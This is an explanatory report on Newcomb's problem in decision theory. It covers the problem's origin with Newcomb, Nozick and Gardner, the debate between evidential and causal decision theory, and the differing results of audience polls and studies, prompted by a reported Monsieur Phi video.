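# Monsieur Phi's video on Newcomb's problem and his poll of viewers

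## Giraud's video and the problem it presents

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. A player faces two boxes. One holds a visible $1,000. The other is closed and contains either a million dollars or nothing, depending on what a very good forecaster of human behavior expected the player to do. The player can take the closed box alone or take both. Philosophers have argued about the right choice since 1969. They call people who would take only the closed box one-boxers and people who would take both two-boxers.

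Thibaut Giraud, a French philosopher who runs the YouTube channel Monsieur Phi, reportedly presented Newcomb's problem to his viewers and asked them what they would do. Searches in French and English found no page, description or transcript for the video, no follow-up and no poll figures, so the video's title, date, wording and sums of money remain unconfirmed. This report therefore uses the standard version from the philosophical literature, which may well differ from Giraud's.

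In 2025 Grasset published Giraud's *La Parole aux machines*, translated as *When Machines Speak* on the bookseller's page at legrandj.eu. In *Robots parleurs*, a review for the online journal La Vie des idées, Anselin (2026) describes the book as a 480-page philosophical introduction to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Giraud opens by claiming that humans have lost their monopoly on language. He disputes the view that these programs only parrot fragments of text, citing research on a model that learned from written records of chess games. Some of its artificial neurons track whether a piece stands on a given square, and when researchers altered those neurons, the model's moves changed to match. Anselin admires the teaching but doubts some of the conclusions, particularly that a system Giraud himself calls a simulator rather than an agent can have "autonomy"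 in its values.

### The standard version

Robert Nozick, the Harvard philosopher who first published Newcomb's problem, restated it in 1974 for the readers of Scientific American. Martin Gardner, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, handed most of his regular column over to him for the purpose. Nozick calls the predictor a "Being" and suggests picturing a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains in order to test a theory of terrestrial psychology. (God would do as well, he adds.) The predictor has already forecast many of this player's choices correctly, along with the choices of many other people in the same game. Events then run in this order:

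1. The predictor forecasts what the player will do.
2. If he expects the player to take only the closed box, he puts $1,000,000 in it. If he expects the player to take both boxes, he leaves it empty.
3. The player chooses.

The player knows all of these rules, and the predictor knows that the player knows them. There are four possible results:

| | Predictor expected one box, so the closed box holds $1,000,000 | Predictor expected both boxes, so the closed box is empty |
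|---|---|---|
| **Player takes only the closed box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Player takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes earns $1,000 more in each column, which is where the argument for two boxes starts. But Gardner also printed the same four amounts in a second table, with the columns sorted by whether the prediction is right or wrong. When the prediction is right, taking both boxes earns $1,000 and taking only the closed box earns $1,000,000. When it is wrong, the amounts are $1,001,000 and $0. Neither choice wins in both columns of this table, and since the predictor is almost always right, the first column seems to be the one that matters. Both tables describe the same game, so showing an audience only one of them slightly favors one of the answers.

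### From Livermore to Scientific American

The problem is named after William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at what is now the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. According to *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre* (2026), a French-language account of the problem, he came up with it in 1960 while thinking about the prisoner's dilemma. In that puzzle, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did than if both did. Newcomb never published his problem, but he discussed it at length with others. The physicist and science-fiction writer Gregory Benford (2010) lists Nozick, Gardner and the Princeton mathematician and physicist Martin Kruskal among them.

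Kruskal passed the problem on to Nozick at a cocktail party, which Nozick called "the most consequential party I have attended," according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about the problem in his dissertation and then in the paper that made it famous, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice." Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, credit that essay with introducing the puzzle to philosophers, and note that Nozick returned to it in 1974 and in his 1993 book *The Nature of Rationality*. They date the essay to 1969, as most people do. Nozick's 1974 piece dates it to 1970, citing the Humanities Press edition of the volume that contained the essay.

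One of the two principles in the title came from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theory most philosophers of the time knew. *Preface to this edition* (2016), from Cambridge University Press, explains that Jeffrey scored an act by averaging its possible payoffs, each weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is, given that they perform the act. The other principle, dominance, favors an act that does better whatever the state of the world. Nozick presented Newcomb's problem as a conflict between the two. Slate, borrowing a word from the Journal of Philosophy, describes the profession's response as "Newcombmania."

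Gardner then brought the problem to a much larger public in a first column published in July 1973. He gives that date himself in his March 1974 follow-up, and *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre* has the full reference, including volume and pages. The entry *Newcomb's problem* on Kris Yotam's wiki wrongly dates the first column to March 1973, probably because the follow-up appeared in March.

According to Benford, Gardner said after the second column that the problem had brought in more mail than any other he had written about. Nozick agreed to read the letters from the first round, which ran to more than 650 pages. He had published his original paper in the hope that somebody would solve the problem and let him stop thinking about it. To his surprise, publishing it was enough to make him stop, but the letters started him thinking about it again.

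### How good the predictor is

Accounts of the problem differ on how accurate the predictor is. Nozick asks the player to have "enormous confidence" in the predictor and writes "almost certainly" whenever he mentions the forecast. *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre* states that the predictor is extremely gifted but not infallible. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, *Newcomb's Problem*, put the predictor's accuracy at 99 percent. In Harvard's *Newcomb's Paradox*, the predictor has played a billion times and has never been wrong.

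All of these predictors are merely reliable. Even the last one could make a first mistake after a billion correct forecasts. An infallible predictor rules out two of the four payoffs, $1,001,000 and nothing, because both require a wrong forecast. The choice then seems to be simply between $1,000 and $1,000,000. The two-boxer wants to compare what each act would earn with the same contents in the closed box, but that comparison now includes outcomes that the rules forbid. So a presenter who says "never wrong" instead of "hardly ever wrong" makes taking one box look much better, perhaps without meaning to.

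The usual argument for taking one box would still hold if the predictor were much less accurate. It compares expected values, meaning the average of an act's possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre* calculates that taking only the closed box has the higher expected value if the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. That threshold depends on the sums of money. If the visible box held $500,000 instead of $1,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75 percent of the time.

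A predictor's overall accuracy can also mislead. Suppose that 99 of every 100 players take only the closed box, and that the predictor forecasts this choice for everybody. He is right 99 percent of the time, yet every two-boxer collects $1,001,000. The problem is meant to involve a predictor who is reliable whichever choice the player makes, and the 50.05 percent calculation assumes this by using the same probability of a correct forecast for both choices.

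The MIT notes raise the question of whether such a predictor could exist, as Gardner's readers had long before. In 13 of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, readers called its conditions impossible or inconsistent, and in four more they argued that the predictor cannot exist because assuming he does leads to a contradiction. George Fredericks, a physicist at the University of Texas, pointed out that the predictor would have to know about every light signal due to reach the player's eyes, and so would need information that travels faster than light. This is a fair objection to a perfect predictor, but it has much less force against one who is right 99 times in 100, since he can miss a few signals and still be that accurate.

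Other readers objected even to a merely reliable predictor. If someone can forecast decisions with near certainty, they said, then nobody is deciding freely, yet the problem asks for a free decision. Nozick was not persuaded, because what the predictor forecasts appears to be a choice. He added that predictability does not logically imply that prior causes fix our decisions, and that events could follow fixed laws without being predictable. Gardner himself eventually joined the doubters. In a 1986 addendum, which *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre* summarizes, he compared the predictor to a village barber who shaves all and only the men who do not shave themselves. No such barber can exist, because there is no consistent answer to whether he shaves himself.

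### When the closed box gets its contents

The dispute also depends on the closed box being full or empty before the player chooses. If the choice could still change the contents, everybody would take only the closed box, because doing so would put the million there. Careful statements of the problem therefore rule this out. *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre* has the predictor make his forecast and seal the boxes several days ahead, and excludes any influence backward in time. MIT OpenCourseWare likewise stipulates that the choice will not change the contents.

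Some of Gardner's readers disputed even this. Mohan Kalelkar, a physicist at Columbia University, suggested that the closed box might be neither full nor empty until someone opens it, much as quantum physicists say that an electron in the two-slit experiment did not definitely go through one slit or the other. Nozick replied with a slightly different setup, in which the back of the box is transparent and somebody sits behind it looking in for a week before the player chooses. The player's decision seems the same, even though the box is now plainly either full or empty.

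Several other readers thought that if anyone ever ran the game as described, we might have to accept that a choice can cause an earlier event. Newcomb challenged them with a variant in which the predictor puts a slip of paper with a number on it in the closed box, and the player wins the million only if the number is prime. Surely a choice can't make a number prime. Nozick thought that believers in backward causation could easily answer that the choice affects which number the predictor wrote down, while arithmetic determines whether that number is prime. The reply works, but a presenter who has to explain all this has strayed from the original question, and it is simpler to exclude backward causation at the start.

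Some of Gardner's readers said their answer depended on whether the predictor made his forecast before or after they first heard of the game. If he made it before, they would take both boxes, since their thinking could not have affected the forecast. If he made it after they had begun to think about the problem, they would do their best to settle on the closed box, so that he could see them doing it. Some of them hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick remarked that those who planned such a switch "gave the predictor too little credit." A predictor that good would foresee the switch. The letters show that people make different assumptions about the timing when nobody specifies it, which matters to anyone who puts the problem to an audience.

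### Closing the exits

A player could make the choice unpredictable by tossing a coin, so Nozick adds a rule that the predictor leaves the closed box empty if he expects the player to decide by chance. That player then gets at most $1,000.

Gardner's readers suggested other ways around the problem. Robert Pitkin, the editor of American Legion Magazine, proposed using a device to scan the boxes so as never to open an empty one. Nozick asked what would stop the predictor from taking this into account. Richard Miles of Los Altos, California, would offer to sell another person the contents of whatever he was about to choose for $10,000. Ralph Goodrich of Castle Rock, Colorado, wrote that he would take only the box with the $1,000, a choice that the rules in Harvard's version allow.

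Newcomb's problem seems to be more than a badly specified question, even though its statement leaves many details to supply. A one-boxer and a two-boxer can both accept everything in the MIT statement, including the 99 percent and the sealed boxes, and still disagree about whether the player should treat the choice as evidence of what the closed box contains. It therefore seems premature to call the matter resolved, as many now do according to *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre*. The French account describes a 2013 analysis by Benford and the mathematician David Wolpert, who argued roughly that bad specification is the whole problem. In their view, the story is loose enough to describe two incompatible games, each with its own probabilities and its own best choice, and the paradox arises when people switch between the games without noticing.

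## The arguments for one box and for two

### The case for one box

If a few thousand people had already played, nearly everyone who took only the closed box would have won a million dollars, and nearly everyone who took both would have won $1,000. One-boxers see no reason to expect a different result this time, so they would rather take only the closed box.

Expected value turns this thought into a calculation. Let p be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the player makes. The two choices are then worth:

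- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

With the 99 percent accurate predictor in MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. For a predictor with accuracy p, the two expected values are equal when 2,000,000 × p = 1,001,000, which gives the threshold of p = 0.5005, or 50.05 percent.

The predictor need not be equally good at forecasting both choices. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the Princeton philosopher David Lewis wrote that the choices tie when the million is more probable by 0.001 given one box than given two. The visible $1,000 is 0.001 of a million. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff only if the difference in probability is larger than that. A predictor who forecasts one box for everybody fails this test, because the million is equally probable whichever choice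 is made.

Evidential decision theory turns this reasoning into a general rule, which is to choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Evidentialists, who follow the theory, score acts by Jeffrey's method. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, lists some attractions of this method. It doesn't use the idea of a cause, which philosophers have never defined to everyone's satisfaction. Following it also never means picking the less desirable of two acts, and even a committed two-boxer should be delighted to learn that they are about to take one box.

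### The case for two boxes

A two-boxer starts from the fact that the money is already in the closed box or already absent. Let q be the probability that it is there, whatever the player now does. Then the choices are worth:

- One box: q × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one whether q is 0.01 or 0.99, so the player doesn't need to know q. As long as both choices get the same weights, the calculation always agrees with dominance, because taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether the million is there or not, and q only determines how much weight each case gets.

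A student in Schwarz's chapter reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that in both cases she would have had more fun without studying. Her argument looks like dominance reasoning, but it is terrible because studying makes her more likely to pass. Her chance of passing is 90 percent if she studies and 20 percent if she doesn't, which gives studying an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying −0.6.

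So dominance holds only when the states of the world are independent of the choice, which can mean causally or probabilistically independent. The contents of the closed box are causally independent of the choice, since nothing the player does will change them, but not probabilistically independent, since the choice is strong evidence about them. One-boxers therefore accuse two-boxers of repeating the student's mistake. Two-boxers answer that she went wrong by ignoring an effect of studying, whereas the player's choice has no effect on what is in the box.

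The two calculations use different probabilities because one event can indicate another without influencing it. The evidentialist's p measures how strongly the choice indicates what is in the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is evidence that the second will also land heads, but the first toss does not affect the second.

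In a 1972 letter to Lewis, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested instead using the probability that the million would be there if the player were to take one box. Since the choice doesn't affect the contents, this probability is q whether the player takes one box or two. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978 into causal decision theory, the view that one should choose the act one can expect to bring about the best outcome. Stalnaker (1980) accepted that a player who has just taken both boxes should bet against finding the million, and that after taking one box it would have been rational to bet on finding it. He saw no cause for regret in this, because a different choice would have changed "only the fair betting odds, not the facts."

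Some one-boxers dispute how two-boxers read the word "if." *Two-boxing is irrational* borrows the example of a man obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep. "If I had got up at 6am I would have gone to bed at 10pm" sounds true when he says it, although the "if" clause describes the later event. "If I had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it" sounds true in much the same way. The paper accepts that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate a meaning of "if" that excludes such readings. That seems right, but a stipulation can't show that a rational player should care about the probabilities it defines.

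Perhaps the most persuasive argument for two boxes goes back to Nozick. Suppose a friend has seen inside the closed box and has agreed to signal which choice would earn the player more. She will signal to take both boxes whether the closed box is empty or full. The player can predict her advice, and so might as well take both boxes without seeing the signal, or without having the friend.

Evidentialists have to admit that they too would take both boxes if they knew what was inside, so they would rather not know. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells calculates that an evidentialist would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking if the predictor is 90 percent accurate, and up to $979,000 if it is 99 percent accurate. It is odd for a rational person to pay so much to stay ignorant. But Wells concedes that evidentialists who pay less than these amounts still end up richer on average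 than two-boxers who look for free.

### Smoking and the gene

Smoking causes cancer, but tobacco companies once promoted the idea that smokers get more of it because some people carry a gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Philosophers use this story, usually called the smoking lesion, to test evidential decision theory. If the story were true, should someone who enjoys smoking give it up?

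Schwarz's chapter works through the case with numbers. Smoking adds 1 to the score and cancer subtracts 10, so smoking scores 1 without cancer and −9 with it, while abstaining scores 0 without cancer and −10 with it. The probability of cancer is 0.8 for a smoker and 0.2 for an abstainer. The evidentialist's calculation gives smoking (0.8 × −9) + (0.2 × 1) = −7, and abstaining 0.2 × −10 = −2. So the evidentialist quits, even though quitting means giving up a pleasure and prevents only a piece of bad news, not cancer. The causal calculation uses the same probability of cancer for both acts, so smoking scores exactly 1 more whatever that probability is, just as taking two boxes yields $1,000 more.

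Most people find it silly to quit for this reason, and evidentialists mostly deny that their theory requires it. Their answer, the "tickle defense," is that the gene works by producing a desire to smoke, which a person can feel before deciding. Suppose someone feels it strongly and concludes that their probability of cancer is 0.8. Lighting a cigarette gives them no further evidence about the gene, so the probability stays at 0.8 whether they smoke or not. Smoking now scores −7 and abstaining −8. For someone who feels no such desire and puts the probability at 0.2, the scores are −1 and −2, so the evidentialist smokes in both cases.

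The tickle defense works well for a gene whose influence people notice, and less well for one that affects their choices without their noticing. It can also undermine the case for one box. If players could feel whatever the predictor measured in their brains, their choice would add no evidence about the closed box, and an evidentialist would take both. Some defenders of evidential decision theory have tried to reconcile it with two-boxing. A one-boxer who wants to keep the tickle defense must hold that players learn more from the choice itself than from anything they notice beforehand. That is plausible if the predictor foresees even last-minute changes of mind, but the case for one box then depends on how well people know themselves.

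The prisoner's dilemma tests the two theories without involving a gene. Suppose each prisoner gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets eight years. One prisoner is 80 percent confident that the partner, who thinks in much the same way, will make the same choice. Silence then means an expected 2.4 years in prison and confession an expected 4, so an evidentialist stays silent. A causal decision theorist confesses, since that saves three years if the partner confesses and one year if the partner doesn't. The tickle defense seems weak here, because the prisoners share a way of reasoning and neither can tell which choice it leads to without finishing it. Staying silent also seems much less foolish than giving up harmless cigarettes, so the causal theory doesn't always match intuition.

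### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", which Lewis took as the title of his paper. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson, 2024) quotes a careful version of the argument by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. They argue that one-boxing has the higher average return and that everyone can see this in advance, so causal decision theorists commit themselves to an option that foreseeably does worse.

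Lewis, a two-boxer, replied that two-boxers like him never had the chance to be rich. For most of them the closed box is empty, so they choose between $1,000 and nothing, and they take the $1,000. Most one-boxers take $1,000,000 when they could have taken $1,001,000. The predictor rewards people disposed to take one box by making them a better offer. Gibbard and Harper concluded that if someone is good at predicting behavior and "rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly ..."

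Wells makes the same point with a game he calls Bluecomb, in which the closed box holds the million if an observer judged the day before that the player has blue eyes. Blue-eyed Blue always takes one box and green-eyed Green always takes both. Blue gets far richer, though he would have another $1,000 a month if he took both boxes, so getting rich isn't proof of choosing well. But in Newcomb's problem the player's choice is the best evidence of what the closed box holds. Bluecomb players already know their eye color, so their choice gives them no further evidence, and an evidentialist would take both boxes too.

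Lewis concluded that the dispute was a standoff. To show evidentialists what it is like to be rational and poor, the predictor would have to announce that from now on he will reward whichever choice is irrational by their standards. He can't, because once people believe that a choice brings a million dollars, that choice becomes rational by those standards. Evidentialists therefore never expect to lose money by being rational, so they can keep treating wealth as a sign of rationality.

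Schwarz's blog post *Poor one-boxers* comes close to the reverse case. A pensioner cares only about the money he can spend today. Each morning he receives a pension, then plays a small Newcomb game with $10 in the open box and either $100 or nothing in the closed one. The pension is $1,000 if he took both boxes the day before and $100 if he took one. When he chooses, he already has today's pension, and he doesn't care about tomorrow's. So the evidentialist takes one box and has $200 to spend on most days. The causal theorist takes both and has $1,010, so here two-boxers can taunt one-boxers for being poorer.

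Schwarz thinks this taunt would be unfair, and that the original is unfair in the same way. But the parallel isn't perfect. The pensioner's wealth today comes from yesterday's choice, and an evidentialist can point out that taking both boxes today is still a sign of having less to spend today.

Wells went further and designed a game that gives every player the same opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 bill. The player can take the box for free, which earns $1,000 on average, or pay $3,000 for it, which loses $2,000 on average. Nobody would pay if that were the whole game, but a predictor has also forecast whether the player will pay, and he controls a light. He turns the light on if the box holds the check and he expects the player to take the box for free, and off if it holds the bill and he expects the player to pay. Otherwise he tosses a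 coin to set it. Looking at the light is free, but declining to look costs $2,000.

With a perfect predictor, an evidentialist who sees that the light is on will pay for the box. Paying then indicates a sure gain of $3,000, whereas taking the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the bill and an average gain of about $2,667. If the light is off, paying again looks slightly better, with an average loss of about $3,667 instead of a certain loss of $4,000. Evidentialists who foresee this spend $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, take the box for free, and lose $1,000 a round on average. Causal theorists look at the light, take the box for free anyway, and gain $1,000 a round.

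Ahmed objected that the two players in Wells's game don't start from the same position, because each knows which theory they will follow later. Weatherson answered that the same is true of Newcomb's problem, where the two-boxer expects the opaque box to be empty and the one-boxer expects it to be full. If the objection works against Wells's game, then evidentialists also can't use the fact that one-boxers end up richer as an argument against two-boxing.

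Weatherson's example is a signaling game in which an evidentialist averages 42 points and a follower of one version of causal decision theory averages 127. If the largest prize is cut from 400 points to 50, the causal theorist's average drops to 39.5, although neither player has any reason to choose differently. Which theory makes people richer therefore depends on the games they play. The one-boxers' best argument, that their choice makes people richer, appears to prove much less than they hoped.

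### Committing oneself before the prediction

Many people who favor one box aren't evidentialists. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that many one-boxers in his undergraduate class agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning would also support taking one box if both boxes were transparent. An evidentialist would take both in that case, since the player can see the money. The students favored one box because they thought that committing to it makes it likely that the million will be there.

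They are right about anyone who hears of the game before the predictor makes his forecast. Such a player should commit to one box if they can, and causal decision theorists agree, because at that point the commitment helps to cause the million. But in Schwarz's sense, committing means turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. When the boxes arrive, that person takes one of them without deciding anything. A causal theorist can therefore hold that it is rational to become a one-boxer and irrational to choose one box. These judgments are consistent because the two acts happen at different times and only the earlier one affects the money. In the standard problem, the player first hears of the game after the forecast, when it is too late to influence it by committing.

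The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn has recommended that people commit now to taking one box, in case they ever meet a predictor. Schwarz is unconvinced, and describes a game called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon fills the closed box only for people who would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everybody takes both boxes in the new game. Those who committed to one box in the original collect $1,000, and the rest collect $1,001,000. Nobody can say which commitment would earn more without knowing which game is more likely.

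A reader commented under the post that the two games are not equally likely. The reader argued that people constantly decide whether to trust others by judging their character, which resembles Newcomb's problem, while vengeful demons are rare. This is a good reply, but it supports being trustworthy in general, which most people have other reasons to be. It doesn't settle whether to take one box or both when somebody has already filled them.

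Others refuse to separate the choice from the disposition behind it. Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, compare a decision to a golf swing, which has to include a follow-through after the ball has gone. In their view, a decision extends over time and has to fit the player's other states of mind. The choice and the prediction therefore share a common cause, they argue, and the usual argument for two boxes fails. This helps explain why nobody can reliably plan to take one box and then take both at the end. But the smoking gene is also a common cause, of both smoking and cancer, and few people think it gives anyone a reason to quit.

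### What the choice indicates and what it causes

Elga's one-act play *Newcomb University* (2020) presents the disagreement in a way that is awkward for both sides. Professor Causey sticks his finger into every electrical outlet he passes and keeps getting shocks. Each outlet has scanned his brain and predicted whether he would touch it. If it predicted that he would, it gives him a shock when he does and a worse one when he doesn't. If it predicted that he wouldn't, it is harmless and plays a pleasant tune when touched. Causey touches the outlets because touching is better in both cases, while students and cats who leave them alone walk by unhurt.

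His colleague Professor Evidentia prepares to fire a stun gun at a visitor, for the visitor's own good. A device has already predicted whether she would fire, and if it predicted that she would not, it gave the visitor twenty shocks last week. Firing now is therefore a sign that the visitor will have had one shock in total instead of twenty. The visitor remembers what happened last week and tries to tell her, but Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears.

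The visitor concludes that both professors are bonkers. Elga points out that their situations differ only in superficial details, so anyone who condemns Causey for touching the outlets ought to side with Evidentia, and vice versa. He suspects that the details mislead us in at least one of the scenes, perhaps because we can't quite believe that the outlets aren't ordinary outlets. A full defense of either theory would then have to explain why the opposite answer is so tempting, which neither calculation does.

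In *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, Horwich asks whether we should act only for the sake of what we might bring about, or whether it is enough that an act is highly correlated with something desirable. He argues that our intuitions about familiar decisions can't settle this. In everyday life, acts that are correlated with a good outcome usually help to cause it. Studying is a sign of passing an exam largely because it helps people pass, so a student never has to ask whether the correlation or the effect matters to her. In Newcomb's problem, taking only the closed box is a sign of a million dollars, but its only effect on the player's winnings is to reduce them by $1,000.

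## The viewers' poll and what it can show

Nozick wrote that almost everyone finds it obvious what to do in Newcomb's problem, but that people "seem to divide almost evenly" over what that is. Yost and Mebius quote him in *The obvious problem that no one can agree on* (2026), a video for the YouTube science channel Veritasium. The figures from Giraud's viewers are missing, and other audiences' votes can't replace them. But those votes differ from one another far more than chance would explain, and the likely reasons would affect any poll of viewers.

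### How other audiences voted

The largest count comes from the Guardian, which put the problem to its readers in 2016. *Notiser* (2017), the news column of the Swedish philosophy journal Filosofisk tidskrift, reports that the sums were in pounds and that the predictor had always been right so far. One box got 53.5 percent of the vote and two boxes got 46.5 percent. Yost and Mebius put the number of voters at more than 31,000.

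Veritasium also polled its audience, and two-thirds of more than 24,000 responses were for one box. The presenters discuss this result in the video, so people voted before the video came out and its arguments can't have swayed them. They may have seen the same arguments elsewhere, though. Yost and Mebius don't give the wording of the poll.

The two results differ by about 13 percentage points. In random samples this large, chance would rarely move either figure by more than about 0.6 points, so the gap must come from who answered or how the pollsters put the question. In both polls, people chose whether to take part, and a large number of votes does not correct for this self-selection. For example, if an audience of two million were split evenly, and 2 percent of the one-boxers but only 1 percent of the two-boxers voted, the poll would collect 30,000 votes and show a two-thirds majority for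 one box.

Philosophers lean the other way, toward two boxes. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for their views on 100 questions. The item in PhilPapers' *Survey questions* reads "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?", so respondents had to know the problem already and decide for themselves what the predictor was like. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* puts support for one box at 31.19 percent, and *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on the web forum Less Wrong, gives 39 percent for two boxes. Both percentages are shares of the 1,071 people who answered and knew the problem well enough. Among the 48 specialists in decision theory, 21 percent favored one box and 73 percent favored two.

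Less Wrong, whose members discuss rationality and artificial intelligence, had asked its readers the same question in 2012. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* gives the full breakdown. There were 726 votes for one box and 78 for two, while 53 people were not sure, 86 did not understand the question and 240 gave no answer. Of the 804 people who picked a side, 90 percent chose one box. Counting all 1,183 people lowers that share to 61.4 percent, which makes Less Wrong look slightly less keen on one box than Veritasium's audience. In a poll with only two options, people who are unsure have to guess or stay out, so the percentages don't show how many were unsure.

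| Who answered | Year | Answers counted | One box | Two boxes | One-boxers among those who picked a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian readers | 2016 | over 31,000 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Veritasium's audience | by March 2026 | over 24,000 | about 67% | not given | unknown |
| Less Wrong readers | 2012 | 1,183 | 61.4% | 6.6% | 90% |
| Philosophers | 2020 | 1,071 | 31% | 39% | about 44% |
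| Decision theorists | 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% | about 22% |

Different denominators also complicate comparisons over time. In PhilPapers' first survey, in 2009, 21.3 percent of 931 philosophy faculty leaned toward one box and 31.4 percent toward two. Both shares were larger in 2020, but the 2009 percentages include people who didn't know the problem, while the 2020 percentages exclude them. The 2020 survey also covered more departments. In those comparable to the 2009 group, 28 percent favored one box and 43 percent favored two. Among respondents who picked a side, two-boxers therefore made up about 61 percent in 2020, compared with 60 percent in 2009. The comparison is rough because respondents in 2020 could endorse more than one answer, but it gives little sign that opinion changed.

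### Two studies with opposite majorities

Experiments should be more reliable than open polls, because researchers can control the wording and check that people have understood it. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two early ones. In 1979 MacCrimmon and Larsson found that 17 of 19 participants would take one box, though some may have thought their choice could change a prediction already made. Shafir and Tversky tried to rule this out in 1992 by making the predictor a computer program that worked from an existing database. Of their 40 participants, 26 still took one box. Shafir and Tversky attributed this to "quasi-magical" thinking, in which people act as though they could influence something without believing that they can.

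The same paper reports two new studies, which replace the boxes with a game show. The player can accept or refuse $1,000 from the host. Before the show, a machine predicted which the player would do, and if it predicted a refusal, $1 million went into the player's bank account. The machine has made two million predictions so far, all of them correct. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to taking one box, and accepting it to taking both. Participants answered comprehension questions about the payoffs and then the main question, "What do you do?" The researchers dropped anyone who failed a comprehension question or an attention check.

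The first study used answers from 99 of the 343 U.S. residents recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Of these, 84 (84.8 percent) refused the money, which meant choosing one box, and 15 took it, which meant choosing two. The second study used answers from 92 of the 320 U.S. residents recruited through Prolific, a similar service. This time 61 (66.3 percent) took the money and 31 refused it.

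Besides the recruiting service, the researchers had changed two things. They added a sentence explaining that the machine collects information about the player before the show and bases its prediction on that, which makes it harder to suppose that the choice causes the prediction. They also increased the number of comprehension questions from two to four. Both questions in the first study concerned cases in which the machine is right, while the four in the second were meant to cover every outcome, including those in which it is wrong.

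The researchers think the extra questions made most of the difference, because Shafir and Tversky had included something much like the added sentence and still found that most people chose one box. They suspect that people follow an unspoken rule of thumb: if two things are very strongly correlated, one must affect the other. Someone who has to work out what happens when the machine is wrong can see that the million is either in the account or not, whatever the player does, and so is less likely to follow the rule. Gardner's two tables of the same four payoffs differ in a similar way, so the choice between them may matter much more than it seems to.

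This explanation is plausible, but the studies can't confirm it, because too much changed at once. The researchers also excluded 71 percent of the participants each time. The harder questions may have changed people's minds, or they may just have filtered out the people who would have refused the money. Assigning people at random to different versions, with one change in each, would separate these possibilities. The printed list of four questions also repeats one and omits the case in which the player takes the money and the machine foresaw it. This is probably a misprint, but if it isn't, participants got two questions about the same wrong prediction.

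A one-boxer could also deny that the second study is more neutral than the first. Half of its intended questions concern what happens when the machine is wrong, although it has never been wrong in two million attempts and the player has every reason to think an error very unlikely. The first study gave no attention to errors, which is hardly neutral either. It is not obvious what an unbiased presentation would look like, and the researchers conclude that answers are very sensitive to how the problem is presented.

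### The reasons behind a vote

The philosopher Dilip Ninan, whose 2014 argument appears in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, thinks it is a mistake to count votes for one box as votes for evidential decision theory. If people reasoned evidentially, they should also feel drawn to give up cigarettes in the story of the smoking gene, where smoking is harmless, and mostly they don't. Ninan suggests that people who hear about an extremely accurate predictor give at least a little credence to the idea that their choice affects the contents of the box.

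According to causal decision theory, a player who is 99.8 percent sure that the choice has no influence on whether the million is there should still take one box. Let e be the probability that the choice does determine whether the million is there. Taking one box gains e × $1,000,000 on average through this possible effect and gives up $1,000 for certain, so it is the better choice whenever e is more than 0.001. The rules of the problem set e at zero, but a voter who doesn't entirely believe them can favor one box and still follow causal decision theory.

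Others have in mind the theory in Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, which treats the decision-maker as a computational process whose results may be correlated with those of other processes, such as a predictor's model of the player. It recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem but gives the same answer as the causal theory in cases like the smoking gene. Yudkowsky argued for one-boxing on Less Wrong, and several readers who commented on the 2012 figures thought his influence explained much of the 90 percent.

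People may also hedge between theories. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* raises the possibility that someone with only modest confidence in one-boxing might choose it because so much more money is at stake if it is right. But in a follow-up poll on Less Wrong, a majority were at least 99 percent confident that one box was correct, so hedging probably doesn't explain many of the votes there. One commenter had no theory and wouldn't let arguments about a boring problem persuade them to risk a million dollars for an extra thousand. Another would take both boxes because the setup looked like a trick.

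Votes for two boxes are no easier to interpret. The causal decision theorist James Joyce distinguishes an act's "auspiciousness," its value as news, from its "efficacy," its value in bringing about good results. He thinks only efficacy should guide the choice, even though taking one box would be better news. The game-show studies tested whether ordinary two-boxers think like this. After choosing, participants imagined waking up after a night out, unable to remember their choice, and said which one they would prefer to learn they had made.

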